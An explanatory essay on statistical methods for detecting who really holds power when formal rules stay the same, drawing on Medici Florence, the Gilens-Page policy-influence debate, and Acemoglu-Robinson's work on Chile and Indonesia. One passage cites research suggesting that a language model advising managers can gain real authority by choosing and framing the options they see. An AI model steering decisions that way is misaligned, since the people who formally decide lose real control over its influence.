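# Empirical methods for detecting de facto power when formal rules are unchanged

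## Power on paper and power in practice

Formal rules assign the right to decide. A constitution may let a president appoint ministers, and a company charter may let a board dismiss the chief executive. It is harder to establish who actually determines the outcome, because influence often leaves no written record. Historians have long studied this question case by case. Economists and political scientists now also use statistics, comparing outcomes across people, places and dates to infer who had power, including where the rules never changed.

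### Rulers without the office

Fifteenth-century Florence is one of the best-documented cases. The republic filled the 37 seats of its three highest bodies by a mix of election and lottery. Neighbourhoods and guilds submitted lists of citizens, a commission voted on the names, and officials put the approved ones into bags. A notary drew names from the bags whenever a term ended, every two to four months. The system was meant to stop any one family from keeping control of the government for long.

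Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, took control of the Florentine republic without abolishing any of its institutions. War had drained the treasury in the 1420s, and he became its largest lender. His rivals exiled him in 1433, but a new government, drawn by lot, recalled him a year later. *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) lists all the state offices he held: three two-month terms as Gonfalonier of Justice, one year on a board of bank officials, and a few commissions. Foreign princes still went to his private palace to negotiate, which annoyed the officials they bypassed. Pope Pius II, who knew him well, said that Cosimo chose the office-holders, decided on peace and war, and was virtually king of Florence, according to History Today's *The Death of Cosimo de' Medici*.

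Contemporaries can exaggerate, but the takeover is also visible in the city's own records. Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture*, used 34,546 draws and 10,375 terms of office between 1393 and 1479. After the Medici rose, the mix of families holding seats changed. Some 145 families with no seat between 1393 and 1426 held about a fifth of the seats over the next thirty years. The obvious measure, the share of seats held by the leading families, does not reveal this change, because it hardly moved and if anything fell.

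Belloc and colleagues then tested, for each surname, whether men of that name were drawn from the bags unusually often or unusually seldom. Before 1427, the surnames that stood out had little to do with faction. Of those drawn unusually often, one belonged to a family on the Medici side and two to families that opposed the Medici. Between 1427 and 1456, every surname drawn unusually often belonged to the Medici network. With several hundred surnames tested, some would stand out by chance, but chance would not explain why those drawn unusually often all belonged to one faction.

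The claim that Florence's rules stayed the same under the Medici needs qualification. *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) attributes Medici control to a grip on the electoral lists and to the *balìa*, an exceptional commission of a kind that rival Florentine groups had already used against one another. Belloc, Drago and Galbiati (2024), in *The Medici's quiet coup*, accordingly limit their claim to the constitutional architecture, which the Medici left formally intact. The offices and the lottery survived, but the family did not rule by money and friendship alone.

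In *Reading The Tea Leaves*, a study prompted by Vladimir Putin's years as prime minister under President Medvedev, Baturo and Mikhaylov calculated that over a hundred effective national leaders, about 7 per cent of all leaders between 1946 and 2008, ran their regimes from a post other than the top one or from no post at all. Haitians call this *politique de doublure*, the politics of the understudy. When Slobodan Milošević reached the end of his last permitted term as president of Serbia in 1997, he became president of Yugoslavia and kept his power, while loyal lieutenants occupied the Serbian presidency. Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua stepped down under American pressure in 1947 and installed a figurehead. The figurehead tried to govern on his own and lasted 26 days, and Somoza then chose a more compliant replacement.

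The 7 per cent is a rough figure. Baturo and Mikhaylov took it from the data behind Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland's *Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (2010), which list nominal and effective leaders separately. Someone had to judge who the effective leader was in each country, so the count misses rulers who hid their power well enough. Baturo and Mikhaylov also point out that a yes-or-no label is too crude for many pairs, because it is often unclear whether the incumbent is a figurehead or the weaker of two partners. Some leaders also changed status. Twenty of the nominal leaders in the data later became effective rulers, among them Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, a figurehead in 1960–62 who later served as president for some 22 years.

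### De jure and de facto, formal and real

The usual names for the two kinds of power come from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (2006) defines *de jure* power as the power that political institutions allocate, for instance through a vote or an office. *De facto* power is what a group has through its wealth, its weapons or its ability to solve the collective action problem, the difficulty of getting many people to act together when each would rather leave the effort to others. Cosimo de' Medici had a great deal of *de facto* power but almost no *de jure* power.

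In their account, what happens in a society depends on formal and de facto power combined. A researcher usually sees only the result, and cannot tell from it how much was due to votes and how much to money. This is a reason to also use "de facto power" in a broader sense, for the ability to shape outcomes in practice, whatever the rules. In this sense, a president who actually runs the government has both formal and de facto power.

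Within a single organisation, the matching terms are formal and real authority. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

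Their explanation turns on who knows what. Take a superior who holds the right to choose a project and a subordinate who looks for projects on her behalf. She can find out what each project is worth to her, at a cost, and succeeds with probability *E*. He succeeds with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not and he is, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because a choice made blind could easily turn out worse. His preferred project therefore goes through with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although he has no right to decide anything. Her expected payoff is

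*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is the value to her of her best project, *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself, and *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the congruence between them: the fraction of *B* that she can expect from his favourite.

A superior with too many matters on her desk therefore loses control even though her rights haven't changed, since *E* falls and (1 − *E*)*e* rises. She may not mind much if *α* is close to 1, because the subordinate's choices then serve her nearly as well as her own would. Close supervision takes up her time and also discourages the subordinate from gathering information. His gain from each extra bit of effort is proportional to (1 − *E*), so the more often he expects her to overrule him, the less effort he makes. Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that give subordinates more real authority, such as urgency or a requirement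 that several superiors agree before intervening.

### Rules that change and rules that do not

Power and rules can come apart in two ways, and they call for different research designs.

Sometimes the formal rules change but the same people keep power. *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, uses the American South after the Civil War as its leading example. Slavery ended and the freed slaves gained the vote. Yet the old elite blocked the plan to give each freed slave a plot of land and a mule, and after the last Northern troops left in 1877 it used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote away. The South again had an economy of low wages, little schooling and repression. Its income per head had been about 70 per cent of the national level before the war and was about 50 per cent in the 1940s. On their own, the income figures are weak evidence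 that the elite kept its power, since a region can stay poor for reasons unrelated to who governs it. The blocked land reform and the lost vote are stronger evidence because the elite brought them about directly.

Researchers can test for de facto power by checking whether wages, taxes or land ownership changed after a reform that shifted de jure power from one known group to another on a known date. If they did not, the group that lost de jure power may have made up for the loss by other means, as happens in a formal model by Acemoglu and Robinson. Another possibility is that the reform did not affect what determined wages.

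In Florence, by contrast, power shifted while the formal rules stayed the same, so there is no reform of the offices to compare before and after. Cosimo's return in 1434 is a poor dividing line because too much else changed at around the same time. In 1427 the republic had assessed every household's wealth for tax, and Belloc and colleagues note that the new taxpayers then wanted a share in government. New families might have entered office even if Cosimo had died in exile. In such cases the researcher has to find something else that changed who held power or office for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study, such as a lottery, an election decided by a handful of votes, or a sudden death.

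### Counterfactuals and confounders

Someone had power over an outcome if the outcome would have been different without them. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the suspected power-holder been absent or wanted something else. Researchers can't observe it, so they have to approximate it with something comparable. The surname test used Florence's own record from earlier decades, when the draw was still as good as random, and looked for Medici influence in later departures from that record.

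A *confounder* is a third factor that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome, making them move together even when neither affects the other. In the Florentine records from before the Medici, for example, men who had served more terms in office were richer, and each extra term went with a rise of about one percentile in the city's wealth ranking of 1427. Office may have enriched these men, but wealth could also have helped them into office, if only because the republic turned away anyone with unpaid taxes. Belloc and colleagues therefore excluded differences in office-holding that might reflect money or talent, and used only those that came from how often a man's name happened to be drawn from the bag. The link between office and wealth then dropped to zero.

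Under the Medici, the association between holding office and wealth grew stronger. An extra term was associated with a rise of 2.85 percentiles in the wealth ranking of 1457 and 4.54 in that of 1480. The same correction does not work for these years, because the draw was no longer random after the Medici takeover. Belloc and colleagues therefore rely on indirect evidence. The association does not shrink when they control for each man's wealth at the previous assessment. The republic had also once paid lenders of all factions about the same interest, but now paid members of the Medici faction significantly more. This evidence makes a good case for self-enrichment, though a weaker one than a fair lottery would have provided.

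### Agreement and influence

In the study of outcomes, *congruence* is agreement between what happened and what someone wanted. *Influence* is the change that their wishes, advice or presence made to the outcome. If taxes fall, the outcome is congruent with the wishes of a voter who wanted lower taxes, but that voter very probably had no influence on it.

If a minister signs 95 of every 100 drafts that an official puts before her, the approval rate alone does not show which of them runs the ministry. In Aghion and Tirole's set-up, suppose that the official always has a draft ready, that the minister studies a draft with probability *E*, and that the two favour the same option with probability *α*. She refuses a draft only when she has studied the matter and disagrees, so she refuses a share *E*(1 − *α*) of them. A refusal rate of 5 per cent fits a minister who studies every draft and agrees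 with 95 of every 100 (*E* = 1, *α* = 0.95). It fits equally well a minister who studies one draft in ten and refuses half of those (*E* = 0.1, *α* = 0.5). In the second case, 90 of every 100 drafts go through unexamined, and she would have refused 45 of them had she studied them.

The official may also write what he expects the minister to want, a possibility Aghion and Tirole set aside by treating congruence as fixed. She may then get her way without reading anything. Florence worked partly like this. Cosimo gave few orders, and a petitioner might leave with only a promise to look into the matter. Padgett and Ansell describe how others struggled to work out his interests and then serve them. A search for commands would therefore have found very little evidence of his power.

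These accounts of the ministry come apart only when somebody's wishes change, for example because a new minister or a new official arrives.

| What lies behind the 95 signatures | The minister's wishes change | The official's wishes change |
|---|---|---|
| She signs without reading | Decisions hardly change; she still signs about 95 | Decisions follow the official; she still signs about 95 |
| He writes what she wants | Decisions follow the minister; she still signs about 95 | Decisions hardly change; she still signs about 95 |
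| She reads everything and happens to agree | Decisions follow the minister; she signs fewer | Decisions hardly change; she signs fewer |

Real ministries will be mixtures of these cases, but the signing rate can never distinguish the top two rows, however long anyone observes it. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing the content of decisions before and after one of the two people is replaced.

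Signatures also cover only the drafts that reach the minister's desk. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a language model advising managers can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even though the managers keep formal sign-off. Park's experiments measure which recommendations the models produce and how hard it is to shift them, but not what managers then do, so the claim about authority is still untested. The same argument applies to the official. If he never drafts the option the minister would have liked best, she cannot sign or refuse it, and the record still shows 95 out of 100.

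## Reputations, recorded decisions and whose preferences prevail

A researcher who suspects that someone other than the minister runs a ministry can look up who holds the important posts, ask well-placed people who really has power, or reconstruct past decisions and note whose preferences prevailed. In the 1950s and early 1960s, American social scientists used all three methods to study their own country and its cities, and they reached opposite conclusions.

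### Offices, reputations and decisions

The *positional* method treats the holders of top posts as the powerful. The sociologist C. Wright Mills largely used it in *The Power Elite* (1956) to study the heads of the biggest corporations, the federal executive and the armed forces. The method needs only a list of offices and names, so two researchers who use it will usually agree. But it assumes that office and power go together, which is what is in doubt here. In Florence, it would have missed Cosimo's power because he held office for only a few short terms.

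Floyd Hunter's study of Atlanta, *Community Power Structure* (1953), made the *reputational* method famous. Hunter collected lists of prominent people from local organisations, asked a local panel to cut them to forty names, and interviewed many of the forty about one another. He asked them, for instance, whom they would choose to decide on a major project. Businessmen dominated the answers. Hunter concluded that a small circle of businessmen informally settled the city's main policies, which elected officials largely carried out.

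The reputational method, which asks informants who holds power, can identify someone like Cosimo de' Medici, whom everyone knew to be in charge. But informants report beliefs, which may be out of date or based on gossip. The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that the question "who runs this town?" presupposes that somebody does. Informants who don't know can still name a plausible candidate, such as the richest banker.

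Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) applied the *decision* method to New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl chose three fields: urban redevelopment, the public schools and the parties' nominations for office. In each, he reconstructed who had proposed, opposed or blocked the main decisions, and counted their successes and defeats. Apart from the mayors and very few others, people who got their way in one field seldom did so in another. Dahl had argued in a 1958 article that, to prove a group rules, a researcher must take a fair sample of important decisions on which the group wanted something different from everyone else, and find that the group regularly won.

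Atlanta may in fact have been more of an oligarchy than New Haven, but each method is also biased towards the result it produced. Interviewers who ask who is at the top will get a short list of names, while a study of contested decisions starts with cases in which somebody resisted.

### Issues that nobody raises

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized the decision method, arguing that power also lies in keeping issues from coming up for decision. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears his colleagues will think him disloyal or expects to lose. The minutes would record no dispute, so a researcher counting wins and losses would miss the case. Such cases became known as *non-decisions*.

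Including issues that never reach a vote can change the count a lot. Suppose the residents of a town have twenty grievances against its biggest employer. Eight reach the council, and the employer loses four of the eight votes. On Dahl's count it wins half the time. If the other twelve never came up because councillors knew that the employer would object, it got its way on sixteen out of twenty. But a grievance can also stay off the agenda because few people care about it or because the council has no money. The researcher has to explain why each of the twelve never came up, with no meeting or veto to reconstruct.

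Opinion polls partly solve this problem, because they record what people want whether or not a politician has taken it up. The largest attempt to answer Dahl's question statistically relies on them.

### Regressing outcomes on preferences

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whose wishes predict what the US federal government does. They used 1,779 cases between 1981 and 2002 in which a national survey had asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific policy change. Gilens and his assistants searched news reports, official data and academic papers to find out whether each change happened within four years of the survey.

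The surveys used different income bands, so for each question Gilens fitted a curve relating support to income and used it to estimate support at chosen income percentiles. The 50th percentile represents the average citizen. The 90th, a household income of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, serves as a proxy for the economic elite.

For organised interests, the researchers coded the positions of groups from *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies, plus ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Their index is

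ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1),

where *F* is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and *O* is the same count for opponents. Because of the logarithms, a second supporter adds more than an eleventh.

They then ran a *regression*, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while the others stay constant:

policy change = *a* + *b*₁(citizens) + *b*₂(affluent) + *b*₃(groups) + error.

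Each predictor runs from 0 to 1, so its coefficient is the estimated rise in the chance of adoption as that predictor goes from its lowest value to its highest.

| Model | Average citizens | The affluent | Interest groups | Variation in outcomes explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each predictor on its own | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 3 to 5 per cent |
| All three together | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 7.4 per cent |

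Average citizens' preferences seem to matter a good deal when they are the only predictor of policy change, but their estimated effect falls to almost nothing once the model includes the preferences of the affluent. With the other predictors held at neutral values, the chance of adoption is about 30 per cent whether few or most average citizens favour a change. It rises from 18 per cent when one in five of the affluent favour the change to 45 per cent when four in five do. Gilens and Page conclude that ordinary citizens often get what they want only because the affluent want it too.

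The polls partly address Bachrach and Baratz's concern with issues kept off the agenda, since they include proposals that Congress never took up. However, Gilens and Page cannot separate proposals that legislators refused to consider from those they debated and rejected, because both count as "no change". The polls also omit issues that no pollster asked about, such as a tax break for a single firm.

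### Ten issues out of a hundred

Most of the controversy arises because middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things. Suppose the two groups agree on 90 of 100 proposals and disagree on ten, and the government does what both want on 60 of the 90. Each of the other ten proposals either passes or fails, so one group must win. If the affluent win all ten, policy matches their wishes on 70 issues and those of middle-income people on 60. The gap is modest even though the affluent won every dispute. The 90 issues on which the groups agree cannot show which one had influence, and adding more such issues would not help.

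Ten cases are also very few. If a fair coin settled each dispute, the affluent would still win eight or more of the ten about 5.5 per cent of the time. By the usual 5 per cent standard, a researcher would therefore need at least nine wins to rule out chance. If the affluent won 70 per cent of disputes in the long run, they would win at least nine of ten in only about 15 per cent of such samples. Most studies of this size would report no detectable effect, even though the affluent had a large advantage.

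The real data look much like the example. Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) found only 185 cases, about one in ten, in which the middle and the affluent were on opposite sides on average. The middle got its way in 47 per cent of them. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 54 per cent, and this range is too narrow because the cases are not all separate decisions. At least nine survey questions concern NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and each counts as another victory for the affluent. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, likewise found that the rich beat the middle somewhat more often than not, but not significantly so. The poor did slightly worse than the other groups. The little inequality there was came mostly from the power of the middle and the rich to block proposals.

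A 47 per cent win rate for the middle does not quite establish equal influence, though. Only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes took place, so a group that opposed everything would have got its way two times in three without influencing anyone. Bashir reports that the middle more often defended the status quo when the two groups disagreed, so it should have won more than half of those disputes by default. It won slightly fewer than half, which hints at some advantage for the affluent, though a much smaller one than the gap between 0.76 and 0.03 suggests.

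Peter Enns, another political scientist, argued in *Relative policy support and coincidental representation* (2015) that the middle class may get much of what it wants even if politicians respond to the affluent, because the two groups have similar preferences. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015) that he had repeatedly distinguished congruence from influence. He also denied that policy matches middle-class wishes often enough to keep the middle class satisfied. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the middle* that he had never claimed it was consistently satisfied. Both accept that the middle class and the affluent often get what they want together and that this coincidence can be worrying, but they disagree about its extent.

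### Errors in the survey answers

Small errors in measuring preferences matter a great deal when two groups nearly always agree. Suppose that in the example a survey puts the middle on the wrong side of one proposal in twenty. Most of these errors fall among the 90 agreed issues, where they create four or five false disputes, about a third of all the apparent disputes. Whenever the government did what both groups wanted on one of these issues, the result is counted as a victory for the affluent over the middle. Equal errors in measuring both groups would tend to cancel out in a simple count like this, and Gilens reports that the income groups' errors were very similar in size.

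In the real data, the estimates of the two groups' preferences also come from the same survey question, so odd wording or an unrepresentative sample can push both in the same direction. Gilens and Page tried to remove this shared error. They found 116 sets of questions that asked about the same matter in the same year, and used the differences within each set to estimate that 17 per cent of the overlap was error. Correcting for this lowered the correlation between the two groups' preferences from 0.94 to 0.78.

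At a correlation of 0.94, only about 12 per cent of the variation in what the affluent want is independent of what the middle wants. The adjustment to 0.78 raises that share to 39 per cent. This matters because the regression can distinguish the groups only by the independent part.

Bashir doubted that the regression was reliable even after the correction. He generated artificial data in which the true coefficient for average citizens was about 0.4, and reported that the method estimated it as practically zero in more than 20 per cent of trials. Gilens reran the code and found two faults. Bashir had converted the outcome to a yes or no after setting the coefficients, which shrank the one for average citizens from 0.41 to 0.30. He had also kept only the roughly 5 per cent of artificial datasets whose simple associations resembled those in the real data, and in these the estimate for average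 citizens averaged 0.11. Without these two steps, fewer than 1 per cent of trials gave near-zero estimates.

Gilens's argument is the stronger one here. He is also right that correlated predictors make estimates less precise without biasing them. The standard error, the usual measure of imprecision, was 0.08 for both groups, which is small compared with the gap between 0.03 and 0.76. But that figure assumes the correction for shared survey error is right, and his reply does not answer Bashir's count of 185 disputes. In 2016 he and Page stood by their central finding in a reply to their critics, which Election Law Blog reposted.

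Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that the estimates change with the amount of shared error the correction assumes, and argues that 17 per cent is almost certainly too high. The true figure is unknown. Leaving the error uncorrected does not solve the problem, because Gilens and Page found the resulting coefficients implausible.

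### Comparing only the gaps

The obvious remedy is to look only at issues on which the groups differ. Gilens did this in *Affluence and Influence* (2012), keeping 723 cases in which support among the poor (the 10th income percentile) and the affluent differed by more than ten points. Separate regressions for the two groups, on a different scale from the table above, gave coefficients of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent.

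Enns argues that the selection itself produced much of this contrast. The 723 proposals divide into those that the affluent liked more than the poor did and those that the poor liked more. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to be adopted. But at any given level of support, the proposals that the affluent liked more passed more often, and the poor tended to give these proposals little support. When Gilens pooled the sets, low support among the poor therefore coincided with frequent adoption, and the upward slope disappeared, an example of what statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. For the affluent, pooling made the slope steeper.

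Enns simulated a world in which the poor and the affluent had the same influence, with a coefficient of 0.164 each. Gilens's procedure returned −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the published results. When Enns added a marker to the real data for which group liked the proposal more, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31.

Enns warns against reading those last numbers as proof of equal influence. He ran further simulations in which only the affluent influenced policy, this time correcting for the paradox by balancing the two sets of proposals. The poor still had a coefficient of 0.31, because their preferences resemble those of the affluent. The data are therefore consistent with both equal influence and the affluent deciding everything.

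In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether proposals passing more often when the affluent like them more than others do, if that is the case, is roughly what people meant by unequal influence. Enns replied that politicians hardly track the difference between two groups' support, and that the pattern also holds for proposals the affluent dislike. For example, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported cutting Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, by $700 million. Adopting that cut would hardly be a victory for the affluent, since most of them did not support it. Others, such as organised lobbies or the very rich, may have favoured the same proposals.

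None of these regressions can test that, because they use the preferences of people at the 90th income percentile, who are not the very rich. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, together earn about that much. Gilens and Page defend using this group as a proxy for the very rich by citing a survey in which the views of the top 2 per cent correlated at 0.91 with those of the top tenth and at 0.69 with the average respondent's. However, the survey's top 2 per cent included only 76 respondents.

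Enns also compared the general public with interest groups, whose positions are nearly unrelated to public opinion. The public's preferences predicted policy at least as well as those of business groups. Because the public's preferences correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent, this is good evidence that policy follows preferences most Americans share, but it does not show whose opinion politicians were following.

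### Recording wishes before the outcome

All these studies need evidence of what people wanted that is independent of the outcome. If a researcher infers the wishes of the wealthy from the laws that were passed, the wealthy will appear to win every time. Recollections gathered afterwards are little better, since people adjust their accounts to fit what happened. The polls that Gilens collected are strong on this point because they preceded the outcomes.

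Even preferences recorded in advance can depend on the outcome an actor expects. The political scientist Mark Smith examined 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a public stand. The Chamber seems to have got its way on 60 per cent or more of the bills in most years. Gilens and Page point out that this success rate measures influence only if the Chamber chose its stands without regard to its chances of winning. A lobby can raise its success rate by staying out of hopeless fights or by joining campaigns already certain to succeed.

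Power may also shape preferences. If wealthy people or officials persuade the public to want what they want, the disputes that could have revealed their influence never occur. Gilens and Page acknowledge that this might help explain why the groups' preferences are so similar. A researcher can detect some of this influence by recording people's preferences before the persuasion starts, though in national politics it is hard to say when that would be.

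Measuring whose preferences prevail is easier in a single organisation. A minister and her official could each write down, before seeing the other's view, what they would do about every matter in their field, including those for which nobody has drafted a proposal. If they differ on one matter in ten, a researcher would need about 400 matters to collect forty disagreements, which is enough to detect a 70–30 split in who prevails about four times in five.

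## Testing whether outcomes changed when the rules did

If outcomes stay the same after a reform, the group that lost de jure power may have made up for the loss, but there are also more ordinary explanations. To tell these apart, researchers need some idea of how the group would undo the reform's effects and an estimate of what would have happened without the reform.

### How an elite can undo a reform

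An influential model, which Acemoglu and Robinson published in 2008, has a few landowners facing a large number of workers. In each period the society either is or is not a democracy, and events follow in this order:

1. Each landowner decides how much to spend on de facto power, for example on bribes, lobbying or armed men. Their combined power is their total spending times *φ*, the amount of power that a unit of money buys.
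2. Chance determines the workers' de facto power, *ω*, because nobody can predict how well so many people will organise. In a democracy the workers also have a fixed advantage *η*, the de jure power that comes with the vote.
3. The stronger side chooses the labour rules for this period (competitive wages, or wages held below that level) and the political regime for the next.

If *M* landowners each spend *θ*, they win in a non-democracy when *φMθ* is at least *ω*, and in a democracy when it is at least *ω* + *η*. Each of them keeps spending until one more unit would bring him less than one unit of expected gain. Winning is worth the same in both regimes: higher profits now and a better position in the next period. Money also buys the same amount of power in both. The landowners therefore stop spending at the same chance of winning, but to reach it in a democracy each of them has to spend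 more:

*θ*(democracy) = *θ*(non-democracy) + *η*/(*φM*).

Suppose the vote gives workers an advantage of 20 units of power, there are ten landowners, and a unit of money buys two units of power. If each landowner spends one more unit of money per period, their extra spending cancels the workers' advantage.

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result *invariance*, meaning that the probability of low-wage rules is the same with and without democracy. Workers still win in some periods and lose in others, so what happened to wages after a single reform is weak evidence either way. Even when landowners completely offset a reform, they visibly spend more to get the same results.

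The workers cannot match the landowners' spending because there are too many of them. Suppose that low wages are worth 1,000 to the landowners as a group, and that one more unit of spending raises their chance of winning by one percentage point. That unit is then worth 10 to the group. With five landowners, a landowner who spends the unit gets back 2, so he spends it. With twenty, he gets back 0.5 and would rather leave the spending to the others. If a million workers shared a prize of the same size, a worker who spent a unit would get back a hundred-thousandth of it. A small elite can therefore overcome its collective action problem even when its members are self-interested, and in the model it becomes weaker as it grows.

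The landowners fully offset the reform only under convenient assumptions, above all that *φ* is the same in both regimes. If democracy makes bribery or violence harder, *φ* is lower there, and the landowners recover only part of what they lost. In the basic model, a somewhat larger reform (a higher *η*) makes the landowners more likely to win, because they lose more under democracy and so spend more to escape it. If *η* is large enough, spending may no longer be worthwhile, and democracy can become permanent.

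In another version of the model, landowners need more power to abolish elections than to bend the labour rules. They are then often strong enough to keep wages low but too weak to end democracy, so elections continue for a long time while labour policy suits the landowners. Acemoglu and Robinson call this *captured democracy*. Low wages can even be more common than they were without elections, because landowners in a democracy spend both to hold wages down and to try to end democracy. This last result needs a further assumption about how the workers' power varies.

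### Comparing changes in Chile

To test whether an elite offset a reform, a researcher first writes down what the new rules should change, and for whom. They then find comparable places that the reform affected less, or at another time, and compare how outcomes changed in the two groups. They also check whether the groups were already diverging before the reform.

*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) applies these steps to Chile's secret ballot. Many Chilean farm workers were *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on a landlord's estate, often for generations. They were better off than the migrant labourers outside, so they stood to lose if the landlord dismissed them. Landlords taught them to sign their names, since only the literate could register, and took them to vote. Each party printed its own ballot paper, so a voter had to ask for the paper of the party he wanted. In the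 paper's model, a landlord controls a worker's vote if the worker would lose more from dismissal than the vote is worth to him, including whatever a party might pay for it.

In May 1958 a new Chilean law replaced the parties' separate ballots with a single official ballot that listed them all. This made it much harder for landlords to see how their workers voted. Landlords' legal rights did not change, since they had never had a right to those votes. If landlords had controlled their workers' votes, the right-wing parties, which were close to the landowners, should have done better before the reform where there were more inquilinos (resident estate workers), and this difference should have disappeared afterward.

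Baland and Robinson divided 246 municipalities into those with fewer inquilinos than the median and those with more. Between 1957 and 1965, the right's share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points in the first group and by 30.3 in the second. The right was losing support across the country, so the smaller fall approximates what would have happened anyway. Subtracting it from the larger fall gives an estimated effect of 14.1 points from the landlords' loss of control.

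This subtraction is called *difference-in-differences*. In a regression with many places and dates it becomes

*y*(*d*, *t*) = *γ* × exposure(*d*) × after(*t*) + *δ*(*d*) + *ρ*(*t*) + error,

where *y* is the outcome in place *d* at date *t*, *exposure* measures how strongly the reform could affect the place, and *after* is 1 once the reform is in force and 0 before. The term *δ* absorbs everything about a place that does not change, and *ρ* absorbs everything that affects all places at once. The coefficient *γ* is the effect of the reform per unit of exposure.

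The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the reform. In Chile, the link between inquilinos and right-wing votes was about equally strong in 1949, 1953 and 1957, even though a populist wave had temporarily broken the old parties' hold in 1953. The link was weaker in 1961 and had vanished by 1965. The check is not conclusive, because a slow drift could easily go unnoticed over three elections.

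Much else changed in Chile around that time. A separate law of 1958 banned pacts between parties in elections for deputies and councillors, and the number of registered voters grew. The Christian Democrats, a reformist party founded in 1957, became popular with rural voters in the 1960s. Their rise could explain why the effect was larger in 1965 than in 1961, but it explains less well why inquilinos stopped voting differently from other farm workers after the reform. But Baland and Robinson had no record of how individuals voted, so they inferred it from the number of inquilinos in each municipality. Their results were weaker under one of their assumptions about who had registered.

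Land prices provide a check that does not depend on counting voters. If landlords could trade their workers' votes for money or favours, an estate was worth more than its harvests, and the secret ballot should have lowered its price. Baland and Robinson (2012) collected prices from around the date of the law for *The political value of land*. Prices fell by about 26 per cent in areas where most estates relied on inquilinos, according to the abstract reproduced in Bellemare's *Land and Politics*. Some of the fall may reflect buyers' fear of what a stronger left would do to landowners, but that fear would also have followed from landlords losing control of the votes.

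The national result alone would have been misleading, because the conservative Jorge Alessandri won the 1958 presidential election despite the new ballot. He narrowly beat the left, which had lost votes to a defrocked priest.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests why the landlords failed to undo this reform. The secret ballot is best understood as a cut in *φ*, since it made the landlords' main tool ineffective. Giving more people the vote raises *η* instead and leaves such tools intact. Some progressive Chileans opposed wider suffrage in 1874 because they expected landlords to deliver the new votes to the Conservatives. Whether a wider franchise raises public spending, a much-debated question studied with the same method, may also depend on whether new voters can vote freely.

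### Mayors who outlived their regime

Chile's landlords lost their means of control on a known date, but Indonesia's old elite had time to prepare. General Soeharto ruled Indonesia from 1965 until May 1998, when protests over corruption and an economic crisis forced him out, which almost nobody had expected a year earlier. Until then, the central government had appointed the mayors of the country's districts, which have about 500,000 inhabitants each. Under the new rules, district legislatures elected in 1999 would choose the mayors, and voters elected them directly from 2005. But the transitional government let Soeharto's mayors finish their five-year terms.

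Those terms began in different years. Appointments had followed each district's own cycle since colonial times, and occasional deaths or early departures had probably pushed the cycles apart. A mayor appointed in 1994 had to leave in 1999, while one appointed in 1997 could normally stay until 2002. Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann (2017), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture*, treat how long each district kept its old mayor during the transition as close to random. The year of appointment was unrelated to a district's earlier public services, economic conditions or support for Golkar, Soeharto's party, and mayors appointed in different years had similar ages, education and careers.

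The extra years mattered because mayors controlled budgets and jobs. Old-regime elites made deals with local army units, which helped them at elections and in return could extort money from businesses. The elites also hired criminal gangs to buy votes or threaten opponents. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues adapted the Acemoglu-Robinson model to this situation. In their version, elites with little time left spend more per period, but those with more time spend more in total, because doing everything at once costs more.

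The study covers 129 districts and measures every outcome in or after 2003, by which time the terms of all Soeharto-era mayors had ended. The main regressions compare districts by the year their last Soeharto-era mayor took office, controlling for island group and party support in 1992. An asterisk marks estimates that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Average | Change per extra year of exposure | Mayors appointed in 1997 compared with 1994 |
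|---|---|---|---|
| Firms paying illegal fees to the army or police | 14% | +2.4 points | +7.6 points |
| Education services per head, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.047 | −0.128 |
| Health services per head, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.061 | −0.068* |
| New mayor or deputy had ties to the old regime | 71% | +10.9 points | +28.7 points |
| Golkar backed the winning mayor | 21% | +13.1 points | +37.6 points |
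| Golkar's vote share, 2004 | 21.6% | +1.6 points | +4.6 points |
| Golkar's vote share, 2009 | 15.2% | +1.4 points | +4.5 points |
| Candidates for mayor | 3.85 | −0.28* | −1.39 |
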